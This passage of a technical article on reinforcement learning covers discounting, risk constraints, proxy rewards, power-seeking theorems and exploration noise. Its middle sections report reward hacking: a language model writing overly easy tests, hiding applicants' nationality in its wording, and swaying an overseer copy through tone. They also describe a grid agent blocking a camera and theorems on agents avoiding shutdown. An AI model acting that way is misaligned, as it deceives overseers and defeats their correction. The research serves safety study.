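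Pitis shows that ordinary discounting satisfies all seven axioms at any γ below 1, so an agent can be rational in this sense while giving distant harm very little weight.

### Measuring danger separately from reward

In a chemical plant, the return might be the plant's yield. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number, especially if lives are at stake. A large penalty usually makes the agent avoid explosions, but the designer still doesn't know how likely they are. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore mark certain states as error states, which end the run, and define risk as the probability of ever entering one. The agent maximises its discounted return while keeping this risk below a limit ω.

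An agent can learn its risk of reaching an error state in the same way as a value function. It receives a separate signal of 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, and the expected undiscounted sum of these signals is the probability of an error. A catastrophe certain to happen in 1,000 steps therefore has a risk of 1, the same as one certain to happen on the next step.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises ξ times the return, minus the risk. It starts at ξ = 0, which gives the safest policy it can find, and raises ξ until the risk exceeds ω. If return and risk have different discount factors, learning may oscillate and never converge. Using the same γ for both guarantees convergence in finite tasks for a fixed ξ, but the agent then learns a discounted risk, which is never higher than the true risk. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the objective with a shared γ is equivalent to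 adding an ordinary penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state.

Discounting the risk weakens the constraint against late violations. At γ = 0.99, certain ruin in 1,000 steps has a discounted risk of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the constraint allows certain ruin if it is at least 688 steps away. A constant 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin per step also makes ruin certain eventually, but its discounted risk is only about 0.09.

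Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. On a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges, γ = 0.9 and a risk limit of 0.13, this produced the same policy as learning with the undiscounted risk. But error states on such a small grid are only a few steps away, so the test shows little about a danger 1,000 steps ahead.

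Limiting undiscounted risk can be impossible in a continuing task. If every policy has at least a tiny constant chance of an error at each step, every policy has a risk of 1 and none meets the limit. The designer has to limit the risk over a fixed period instead. In either case, someone has to know which states count as errors and how much risk is acceptable.

### Always keeping a way back to safety

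*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses discounting to train an agent to return to safety. The designer specifies a small base set of states and a controller that can provably keep the system there forever. A backup policy then learns to reach this set. With a discount factor β below 1, the policy's value is β^N if it reaches the set safely after N steps, and 0 if it enters an unsafe state first or never arrives.

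A late failure is therefore worth no more than an early one. At β = 0.99, a safe arrival after 1,000 steps is worth only 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, but that is still more than any failure. This ordering holds only if outcomes are not random. If chance played a part, the agent would prefer a 50% chance of arriving in 10 steps, worth 0.45, to a certain arrival in 100 steps, worth 0.37.

The backup policy doesn't have to be perfect, because a second mechanism enforces safety. Before each action, the system calculates where the backup policy would lead. If the chosen action would rule out a safe return to the base set within a fixed time, the system replaces it with the nearest action that keeps that return possible. The agent still maximises a discounted reward, but it can't take an unsafe action of this kind, however large the reward. It therefore doesn't have to foresee a catastrophe 1,000 steps away.

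Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to follow a vertical loop rising above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method 10 times and ran 1,000 test flights after each training run.

| Method | Flights without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained learning (SAC-Lagrangian) | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
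| Constrained learning (CPO) | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Learned backup policy with enforced safety | 100% | 0.59 m |

Without the enforcement after training, every flight had at least one violation, so the safety came from the enforcement, not from what the agent had learned. The ceiling is also a nearby danger, and the experiment didn't include a harm that develops over a thousand steps. The guarantee requires the designer to know the system's dynamics, which states are unsafe, and a base set of states that is safe forever. If a slow harm such as wear or pollution is missing from the model, the system may wrongly calculate that a safe return is still possible.

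## Why is reward maximisation said to lead to extreme actions?

An extreme action lies at the edge of the agent's permitted range, or far from anything the designer had in mind. Maximising reward can lead to such actions for at least three reasons, which critics often treat as one. The highest reward often lies at the edge of the range, the reward may leave out things the designer cares about, and an expected sum of rewards doesn't measure how often the agent ends in ruin. All three can occur at any discount factor, unlike the reckless choices that discounting itself causes.

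### Full power in one direction or the other

Suppose a warehouse robot has to cover 100 metres of corridor as fast as possible and stop at the end. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for the first 50 metres and brake fully for the rest, which takes 20 seconds. With half the acceleration and braking, it would need about 28 seconds. Engineers call a controller that uses only the two ends of its range an on-off or bang-bang controller. Work from the 1950s and 1960s proved that such controllers are optimal for many tasks where time matters.

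Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why reinforcement learning agents often end up with the same behaviour. They assume that an action a, such as the force of a motor, lies between −1 and 1 and affects the robot's motion in proportion to its size. Let m be the value that one more unit of force would add through its effect on later states, and let c(a) be the cost of the action itself. At every moment, the best action is the one that maximises

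m·a − c(a)

If actions cost nothing, this is a straight line, which is highest at one of its ends. The agent therefore uses full force in one direction, unless m is exactly zero. Costs change the best action as follows.

| Cost of the action | Best action at m = 0.5 | at m = 1.5 | at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its size | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its square | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

With a penalty proportional to the size of the action, the best action is either to do nothing or to go to an extreme. A penalty that grows with the square of the size makes a moderate action best, until m is large enough that the best action is again at the edge of the allowed range. When the objective is a straight line, changing the discount factor can change its slope m, but its highest point is still at one end of the range.

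Seyde and colleagues then tested how much worse agents perform when they can take only extreme actions. In four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2), they replaced the usual policy, which draws each action from a bell curve, with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each motor. On simulated robot tasks, these agents generally did as well as the ordinary ones. Although the ordinary agents could choose moderate actions, they also moved towards the extremes, most clearly when spinning an object with a finger, walking on two legs and running on four.

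The on-off agents might have done well only because large actions helped them explore. To test this, Seyde and colleagues trained new agents to imitate an ordinary agent that had already been trained. The new agents limited to extreme actions did about as well as the others on every task except Humanoid, so moderate actions mattered little on the other tasks.

Penalising large actions and sudden changes reduces this behaviour, and it made the robots' movements smaller and smoother. However, the four-legged robot then received less of the original reward, and its new gaits coped only slightly better with disturbances such as sensor noise. A penalty can also stop an agent from learning at all. On tasks where reward was rare, ordinary agents with a large action penalty learned to stay still and received no reward, because moving always incurred the penalty and they hadn't yet found the reward.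 The on-off agents couldn't avoid the penalty, so they kept moving and solved the tasks.

Extreme actions of this kind often maximise the agent's reward. They become a problem on a real robot if the designer left energy use and wear out of the reward, because constant full power wastes energy and wears out the motors.

### A reward that leaves something out

The reward that a designer programs is a proxy for what the designer wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study incomplete proxies in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but all of them use up limited resources. The proxy counts only some of these attributes, and the agent raises the proxy as high as it can.

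If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the proxy couldn't have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table adds an invented starting point and a minimum of 0 for each score.

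| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the proxy would think the agent was steadily improving.

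The harm is limited here because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large if an attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough and the problem meets one further condition. Loosely, the condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this holds.

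A made-up example shows why the condition matters. Suppose a factory can trade clean air y for output x one for one, and x + y can't exceed 0. Its owner's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further unit of output or clean air adds less than the one before. At x = y = 0, the utility is −2. An agent that maximises output alone lowers the utility to about −148 at x = 5 and about −22,000 at x = 10. But if the utility were x + y, each unit of output would make up for the clean air lost, and the same agent would do no harm.

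The result also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, that the agent raises the proxy as far as possible, and that nobody changes the proxy. If keeping the air clean didn't lower output, the agent would have no reason to pollute it. An agent that stopped partway might leave everyone better off, as the recommendation system does up to the second row of the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the agent keep the missing attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when the missing attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to let a person revise the proxy at regular intervals by comparing how much value each attribute adds per unit of resources. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue adds 0.5 and diversity adds 0.07, so pursuing revenue is right. Once all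 four scores reach 5, each adds 0.1, and the person should stop the agent or change the proxy. This second remedy works only if the agent never wastes resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something the true reward doesn't. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward M for reaching its goal, but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere. The proxy also rewards a state that is only a means to the goal, and the agent can earn M/20 per step by staying there. If a round trip to the goal takes more than about 20 steps, the policy with the highest average proxy reward never goes to the goal. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because an agent that maximises average reward already counts all future steps equally.

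### A high average and almost certain ruin

Neither of these problems depends on chance. Betting shows what can go wrong when outcomes are random, even if the reward includes everything the designer cares about.

Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit of money and can make 20 even-money bets, each with a 60 per cent chance of winning. If it stakes a share f of its money, a bet multiplies its expected money by

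0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

This is another straight line, so the maximum is at the edge, where the agent stakes everything. Staking everything 20 times multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. But the agent has any money left only if it wins all 20 bets, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If it does, it ends with more than a million units.

The Kelly stake, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2.

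| After 20 bets | Staking everything | Staking 20% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 38.3 | 2.19 |
| Median wealth | 0 | 1.50 |
| Chance of having any money left | 0.00004 | 1 |
| Chance of having less than at the start | 0.99996 | 0.40 |

Expected wealth is sometimes the right measure. If a fund ran a million independent agents that each staked everything, about 37 would probably survive, with about 38 million units between them. That is far more than the fund would make with the Kelly stake. But someone who owns a single agent can't share in the winnings of the others.

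If the reward is the wealth left after the last bet, changing the discount factor γ doesn't affect the agent's choice, because γ scales the value of every strategy equally. Using the logarithm of wealth as the reward does help, because an agent that maximises its expected reward will then choose the Kelly stake. Another option is to limit the probability of ruin separately, as in the constrained methods of the previous section.

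### Robots that fall because falling is cheap

Most training tasks are less extreme than this, because the reward per step is limited and the agent can't double it by taking a risk. But in an expected sum, each accident still counts only as lost reward. Wan and colleagues counted how often their simulated robots fell when a fall lost them little reward.

In the five continuing tasks where the simulator resets the robot after a fall, the agent loses 10 reward for each fall. Wan and colleagues trained some agents on these tasks and others on episodic versions, where a fall ends the episode, then ran both for 10,000 steps on the continuing tasks. On Humanoid, soft actor-critic (SAC) averaged a reward of 8.01 per step after continuing training and 6.16 after episodic training, but the agent with continuing training fell 163.5 times on average, while the one with episodic training fell 1.4 times.

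The difference comes from how much reward the agent loses when it falls. In the continuing task, it loses little more than one step's reward per fall, and 163.5 falls reduce the average reward by only about 0.16 per step. In the episodic task, it loses all its later reward, which is worth up to about 600 at γ = 0.99 and 6 units per step.

Wan and colleagues also trained agents on the continuing task with fall penalties of 1 and 100. The table gives the Humanoid results, with the penalty left out of the reward.

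| Algorithm | Falls at penalty 1 | Falls at penalty 100 | Reward per step at penalty 1 | Reward per step at penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 337.8 | 75.6 | 7.76 | 7.47 |
| TD3 | 274.6 | 5.5 | 6.21 | 7.78 |
| SAC | 215.3 | 2.2 | 7.64 | 7.61 |
| PPO | 201.7 | 111.8 | 7.66 | 6.28 |

For SAC, the higher penalty prevented 99 per cent of the falls with almost no loss of performance. The robot could therefore run just as fast without falling, but the low penalty provided little incentive to learn to do so.

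The results were less clear on other tasks. Across 20 combinations of task and algorithm, agents trained on the continuing task earned more reward in 16 and fell more often in 13. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced falls in 15. With the higher penalty on Ant, a four-legged robot, DDPG and TD3 lost more than a third of their reward and fell slightly more often. SAC's falls on Walker2d rose from 76 to 198, although the runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance. A higher penalty makes falling less attractive to an agent that learns well, but it can also make the task harder to learn.

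### Does a shorter horizon help?

A shorter horizon doesn't remove any of these three causes. Even at γ = 0, a linear reward is highest at one end of its range, a proxy reward can leave out things that matter, and a gambler can stake everything on the next bet. But a shorter horizon may prevent extreme plans that take many steps, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies when such plans are optimal. It defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state itself and rescaling for γ. Shutdown gives an agent little power because it leaves only one possible future. The paper then examines how many reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

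An invented task shows how the answer depends on γ. An agent can shut down, in which case it receives the same reward at every step from then on. Or it can keep running, pass through d other states, and then choose one of N final states to stay in. Draw the reward of every state independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N such rewards is N/(N+1) on average, and the probability that it's best to keep running is

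1/2 + γ^d · (N/(N+1) − 1/2)

With nine final states to choose from, this gives the following probabilities.

| Steps until the agent can choose (d) | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 65% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the next reward from each choice, and neither choice has an advantage. As γ rises, the extra options available later count for more. The factor γ^d also reduces the weight of a catastrophe d steps ahead, so an agent that discounts heavily enough to ignore distant power also ignores distant harm.

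Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, but it requires certain symmetries in the environment. If one action leads to a copy of everything that a second action makes possible, plus something more, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second at every γ. Few environments are so symmetrical. The requirements are easier to meet for average reward, where the theorems imply that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Optimal policies may also tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1, but this is a conjecture.

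These theorems are based on counting reward functions, but designers don't pick reward functions at random. They also describe optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address both points by assuming that training leaves the agent with a goal chosen at random from all those that fit its behaviour in training. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training.

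An agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward once, while an agent that carries on can return to some other states repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits to one of these states is greater than 1, swapping that state's reward with the shutdown state's turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. If n states meet this condition, at least n goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown, a share of at least n/(n+1).

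The discount factor determines how many states count towards the guarantee. If the agent reaches a state on step d and never leaves, that state's discounted visit count is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). This is greater than 1 for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. A lower γ therefore weakens the guarantee, but one nearby state is enough for at least half of the goals to favour carrying on.

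The weakest assumption is that the agent's goal is chosen at random, because training might favour goals that are simple or close to what the designer wanted. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations, no measure of power ranks the agent's options, so the theorems don't predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that such theorems are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

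### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

If a short horizon makes long plans unrewarding for an agent, someone else could supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. They focus on hacking that takes several steps, because an overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step.

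The agent trains with γ = 0, so it learns to maximise only the reward for its present action. That reward is the ordinary reward for the step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, which can be a person or a model, has to predict this without observing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn to take a useful first step if the overseer recognises why it is useful, but it gains nothing by preparing a trick that would increase its reward only later.

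Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but overly easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

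In the second task, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's decisions matched the original "correct" ones much less often, but the decisions of the model trained with MONA didn't.

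The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game in which the agent has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, but agents with a one-step horizon did not. With noisy approval scores, an agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating.

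The approval has to be based on a predicted outcome rather than an observed one. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the hacking returned.

In the delayed catastrophe, the ruinous option gives 1 extra unit of reward per step, and an agent with γ = 0 chooses it however large the final loss is. The agent will choose the safe option instead if the overseer's approval for it is higher by just over 1 at the moment of choice. MONA can therefore make a short-sighted agent avoid distant harm, but only if the overseer foresees it, because harm that nobody foresees has no effect on training.

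However, an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand, such as the surprising move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

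Good approval scores may be hard to obtain in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the game's perfect approval scores with those of a trained classifier. The best version never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. Most had not learned the task, so the absence of cheating is little evidence that learned approval is safe.

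### Does a trained agent really maximise reward?

Much of the criticism assumes that a trained agent seeks the highest possible reward. One reply is that it may not, because reward in training is a signal that strengthens whatever the agent has just done, and the agent doesn't need to represent or want it. If the agent never happens to block the camera, reward can't strengthen that behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward.

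This doesn't make the agent safe, since it may learn some other goal. Krakovna and Kramar give the example of CoinRun, a game in which the agent earned reward in training by reaching a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It was neither maximising its reward nor doing what its designers wanted.

Another reply is that designers rarely maximise reward alone. They often add a penalty for moving away from a familiar policy, which is a form of regularisation. A common version subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new policy differs from the familiar one, from the reward. The best policy's probability for each action is then the familiar policy's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

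Suppose the old policy takes an extreme action once in a million times, and this action earns a reward 10 higher than any other. The new policy takes it about 2 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.8 per cent of the time at β = 0.5. Regularisation can therefore keep an agent close to familiar behaviour, but not if the reward is large enough or β is small enough. Farquhar and colleagues expect regularisation, together with correcting the reward whenever someone notices a hack, to work in the short term, but they think both will fail once models learn strategies that people don't understand.

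Despite these two replies, reward hacking still occurs in recent experiments. In the loan task, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept its penalty for mentioning nationality below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scoring higher than it could have without using nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality would have earned a reward, and the model still hid its use of nationality. They attribute this to a reluctance to mention nationality that the model had before this training. Its earlier habits therefore affected how it cheated but didn't stop it from cheating. In the Camera Dropbox data that Heath re-examined in 2026, a small network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and played as intended in 7.7 per cent. An agent can learn to cheat without having reward as its own goal, as long as cheating occurs during training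 and earns more reward. The researchers designed both tasks so that cheating would earn more reward, so these figures aren't estimates of how often deployed systems cheat.

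## How does exploration noise show an agent what its actions do?

Without exploration, the warehouse robot never tried taking care, so it never learned that taking care was better. When rewards are random, an agent can make the same mistake even after trying every action. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1.5 and is the better choice. The agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing B if they are equal.

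In half of all runs, B gives a reward of 0 on the first try. Its average is then 0, so the agent takes A on every later step, and B's average never changes. Even if B gives 3 at first, later rewards of 0 can bring its average below 1, and the agent then never tries it again. Overall, the agent settles on the worse action in about 62 per cent of runs.

The usual correction is ε-greedy choice, which picks a random action on a small fraction ε of steps. At ε = 0.1, the agent takes B on one step in twenty even when B looks worse. If the second try gives a reward of 3, B's average rises to 1.5 and the agent switches to B. If it doesn't, the agent keeps trying B occasionally, and in the long run B's average settles near 1.5. The agent then receives an average reward of 1.475 per step, because it still takes A on one step in twenty.

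Designers often lower ε during training to limit this drawback. If ε is 1/t at step t, the number of random choices grows without limit, while their share of all steps shrinks to zero. But the agent makes only about 14 random choices on average in the first million steps.

### Softmax choice and the entropy bonus

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Exploration and Exploitation*, point out that ε-greedy choice picks very bad actions as often as promising ones that aren't quite the best. Softmax choice avoids this by making the probability of an action depend on its estimated value:

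P(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. If the estimates are 1 for A and 0 for B, the agent takes B 48 per cent of the time at τ = 10, 27 per cent at τ = 1, and about once in 22,000 steps at τ = 0.1. The temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10. (Language models can pick each next word with the same formula.)

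Another way to keep an agent's choices random is to pay it for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state measures how unpredictable its action is:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds αH to the reward at every step, where α sets the size of this bonus.

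Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and α = 1. Always taking A scores 1 + 0 = 1. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. The best possible score is 1.31, which the agent gets by taking A 73 per cent of the time. Softmax choice gives the same probabilities at τ = 1. In any single choice like this one, the best policy is the softmax with temperature α.

Unlike ε-greedy choice, an entropy bonus changes the agent's goal. An agent with a fixed α still sometimes takes the worse action, however accurate its value estimates are, and it also prefers states where it can act randomly without losing much reward. Most versions of SAC therefore adjust α automatically to hold the average entropy near a target. A common target is −1 for each dimension of the action (entropy can be negative when actions are continuous). If actions range from −1 to 1, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09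 for a bell curve well inside the range. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) note in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the target usually stays constant, so the agent has to remain about equally random even after it has found the best policy.

### Noise on continuous actions

A motor can exert any force within its range, so the agent can't list its actions and try each one. DDPG and TD3, two of the algorithms from the robot experiments, train one network to output a single action μ(s) for each state, and another to estimate the value Q(s,a) of any action there. They explore by adding noise:

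a = μ(s) + σε

where ε is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the scale. If the network outputs a force of 0.30, σ is 0.1 and the draw is −0.5, the robot applies 0.25.

Without noise, the robot would always apply a force of 0.30 in that state, so its data would contain no information about whether more or less force is better. Suppose that with noise, returns average 4.9 after a force of 0.25 and 5.1 after 0.35. The average return then rises by about 2 per unit of force, so the algorithm changes the network to output a little more force in that state.

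A larger σ makes this slope easier to measure. If the returns have a random part with standard deviation s, the typical error in the slope after n tries is s/(σ√n). With s = 1, the agent needs about 400 tries at σ = 0.1 to reduce the error to 0.5, but only 100 at σ = 0.2. However, more noise also makes the agent act less like the policy it is trying to improve.

SAC draws its actions from a bell curve whose centre μ(s) and width σ(s) both come from the network, and then squeezes the result into the permitted range:

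a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ε)

The amount of noise can therefore differ between states. When researchers test a trained agent, they usually turn the noise off and use the centre alone.

TD3 also uses noise to smooth out errors in the value network, which is separate from exploration. To update Q(s,a), it needs an estimate of the value of the next state s′, so it takes the action the policy would choose there, adds a small random amount, and looks up the value of the result. The robot never carries out this action, so the noise adds nothing to its data. Suppose the network wrongly gives a value of 20 to a band of forces 0.02 wide, and correctly gives 10 to all others. Training would push the policy towards the false peak. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, an action aimed at the middle of the band lands inside it only about 4 per cent of the time, so the average value used for learning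 is about 10.4 instead of 20.

### Why noise should last

Independent draws tend to cancel out. If an agent takes 10,000 steps of length 1 along a line, each randomly forwards or backwards, its typical distance from the start is √10,000, or 100. If it holds each random direction for 100 steps, it makes 100 independent moves of length 100, and the typical distance is 100 × √100, or 1,000. In general, holding each direction for k steps multiplies the typical distance by √k without making the steps any larger. This matters in many robot tasks because actions often set a speed or a force, and the robot's position depends on their sum over time.

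Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which DDPG originally used, produces such lasting pushes. Each value starts from the last one:

ε_t = ε_{t−1} − θε_{t−1}·dt + σ√dt · (a fresh random draw)

The second term pulls the noise towards zero, and the third pushes it in a random direction. Hollenstein and colleagues took θ = 0.15 and dt = 0.01 from a widely used software library. With these settings and σ = 0.5, a noise value of 0.4 becomes 0.3994 on the next step, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The pull towards zero is so weak that the effect of a push takes several hundred steps to fade.

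Coloured noise lets the designer choose how long pushes last. Any noise sequence is a mixture of slow and fast waves. In white noise, which consists of independent draws, all frequencies have the same power. In coloured noise, the power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, so halving the frequency doubles the power in pink noise (β = 1) and quadruples it in red noise (β = 2). To make coloured noise, a program splits a random sequence into its frequencies, multiplies each by f^(−β/2), recombines them and rescales the result. Each draw then has the same distribution as in white noise, and only the order of the draws is different. SAC is off-policy, so a designer can replace its white noise with coloured noise and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

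López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, moved a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. A measure of jerkiness also fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red. Smoother movement matters on real robots because jerky commands cause vibration and wear out the motors.

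Noise that carries an agent further doesn't always explore better. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) simulated random paths of 10,000 steps inside a square. The paths stayed near the centre with white noise and tended to get stuck at the edges with red noise. Noise with β between 0.5 and 1 covered the square best. White noise would do better in a smaller square and red noise in a larger one.

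### Noise on the policy itself

Noise can also last because it changes the rule the agent follows. With parameter noise, which Plappert and colleagues proposed for deep reinforcement learning, the agent adds random amounts to the weights of its policy network and uses the altered network for a whole episode. Suppose a robot's speed is 0.5 times its distance from a shelf, and the noise changes this weight to 0.6. The robot then approaches every shelf 20 per cent faster for the rest of the episode, which tests one consistent change to its behaviour. Independent action noise would only make it speed up and slow down at random.

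The same noise on a weight can have a large effect in one network and almost none in another. The method therefore compares the altered network's actions with those of the original, and increases the noise if they differ too little or reduces it if they differ too much. NoisyNet, a related method, gives each weight the form m + uε, where ε is random noise, and learns m and u during training. Training can then reduce u for weights where randomness lowers the return, so nobody has to set a schedule for the noise.

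State-dependent noise is a compromise between action noise and parameter noise. It leaves the policy network alone and adds a random function of the state to its output:

a = μ(s) + w₁z₁(s) + w₂z₂(s) + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are features of the state, and the agent draws the random weights w only occasionally, for example once per episode. If the features are 0.5 and 1 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.1, the robot adds 0.2 to its action every time it is in that state during the episode. Similar states receive similar additions, so the movements are smooth. A version called gSDE has made it possible to train real robots directly.

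### What the comparisons found

In an earlier comparison, Hollenstein and colleagues used Mountain-Car, a task in which a car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill and must swing back and forth to gain speed. Reaching the top adds 100 to the score and using force subtracts a little, so a car that stands still scores 0 and one that tries and fails scores below 0. Without learning, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.6 and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise at σ = 0.5 had almost the same average return, −30.2 and −30.4. But DDPG, TD3 and SAC solved the task when trained with this Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and failed when trained with this Gaussian noise.

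But neither type of noise was better overall when Hollenstein and colleagues went on to train 14,400 agents, covering six tasks, four algorithms, both types of noise, five noise scales and three schedules. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise gave better policies on Mountain-Car and Hopper, the one-legged robot, while Gaussian noise was better on Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target.

The scale of the noise mattered more than its type on most tasks. On Hopper, scale accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in results and type for 2 per cent. Results on Hopper got worse as noise increased, because the robot fell. Results on Mountain-Car got better, and even Gaussian noise succeeded at a large enough scale. At the largest scale, σ = 1.7, more than half of Gaussian draws fall outside the permitted range and become full force in one direction or the other, much like the on-off control described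 in the previous section. Reducing the noise during training gave better policies than constant noise on four of the six tasks and worse policies on one.

Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues tested intermediate colours with SAC and a similar algorithm, MPO, in *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (2023). Pink noise clearly beat both white and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of tasks, and they recommended it as the default. López and Cruz report that pink noise did about as well in that study as the best fixed colour for each task.

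Tests from 2026 give weaker support for a single default. López and colleagues compared seven kinds of noise on 12 tasks, including mazes and walking robots, with ten runs each for SAC and TD3. Moderately correlated noise, including pink, beat white noise with SAC but not with TD3, and red and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did worst overall. A schedule modelled on the movements of four infants had the highest average score. The β of the infants' movement noise rose from about 0.7 at 8 weeks of age to 0.9 at 30 weeks. But the schedule came first in only one of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm, and it beat white noise in 56 per cent of 240 paired runs, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

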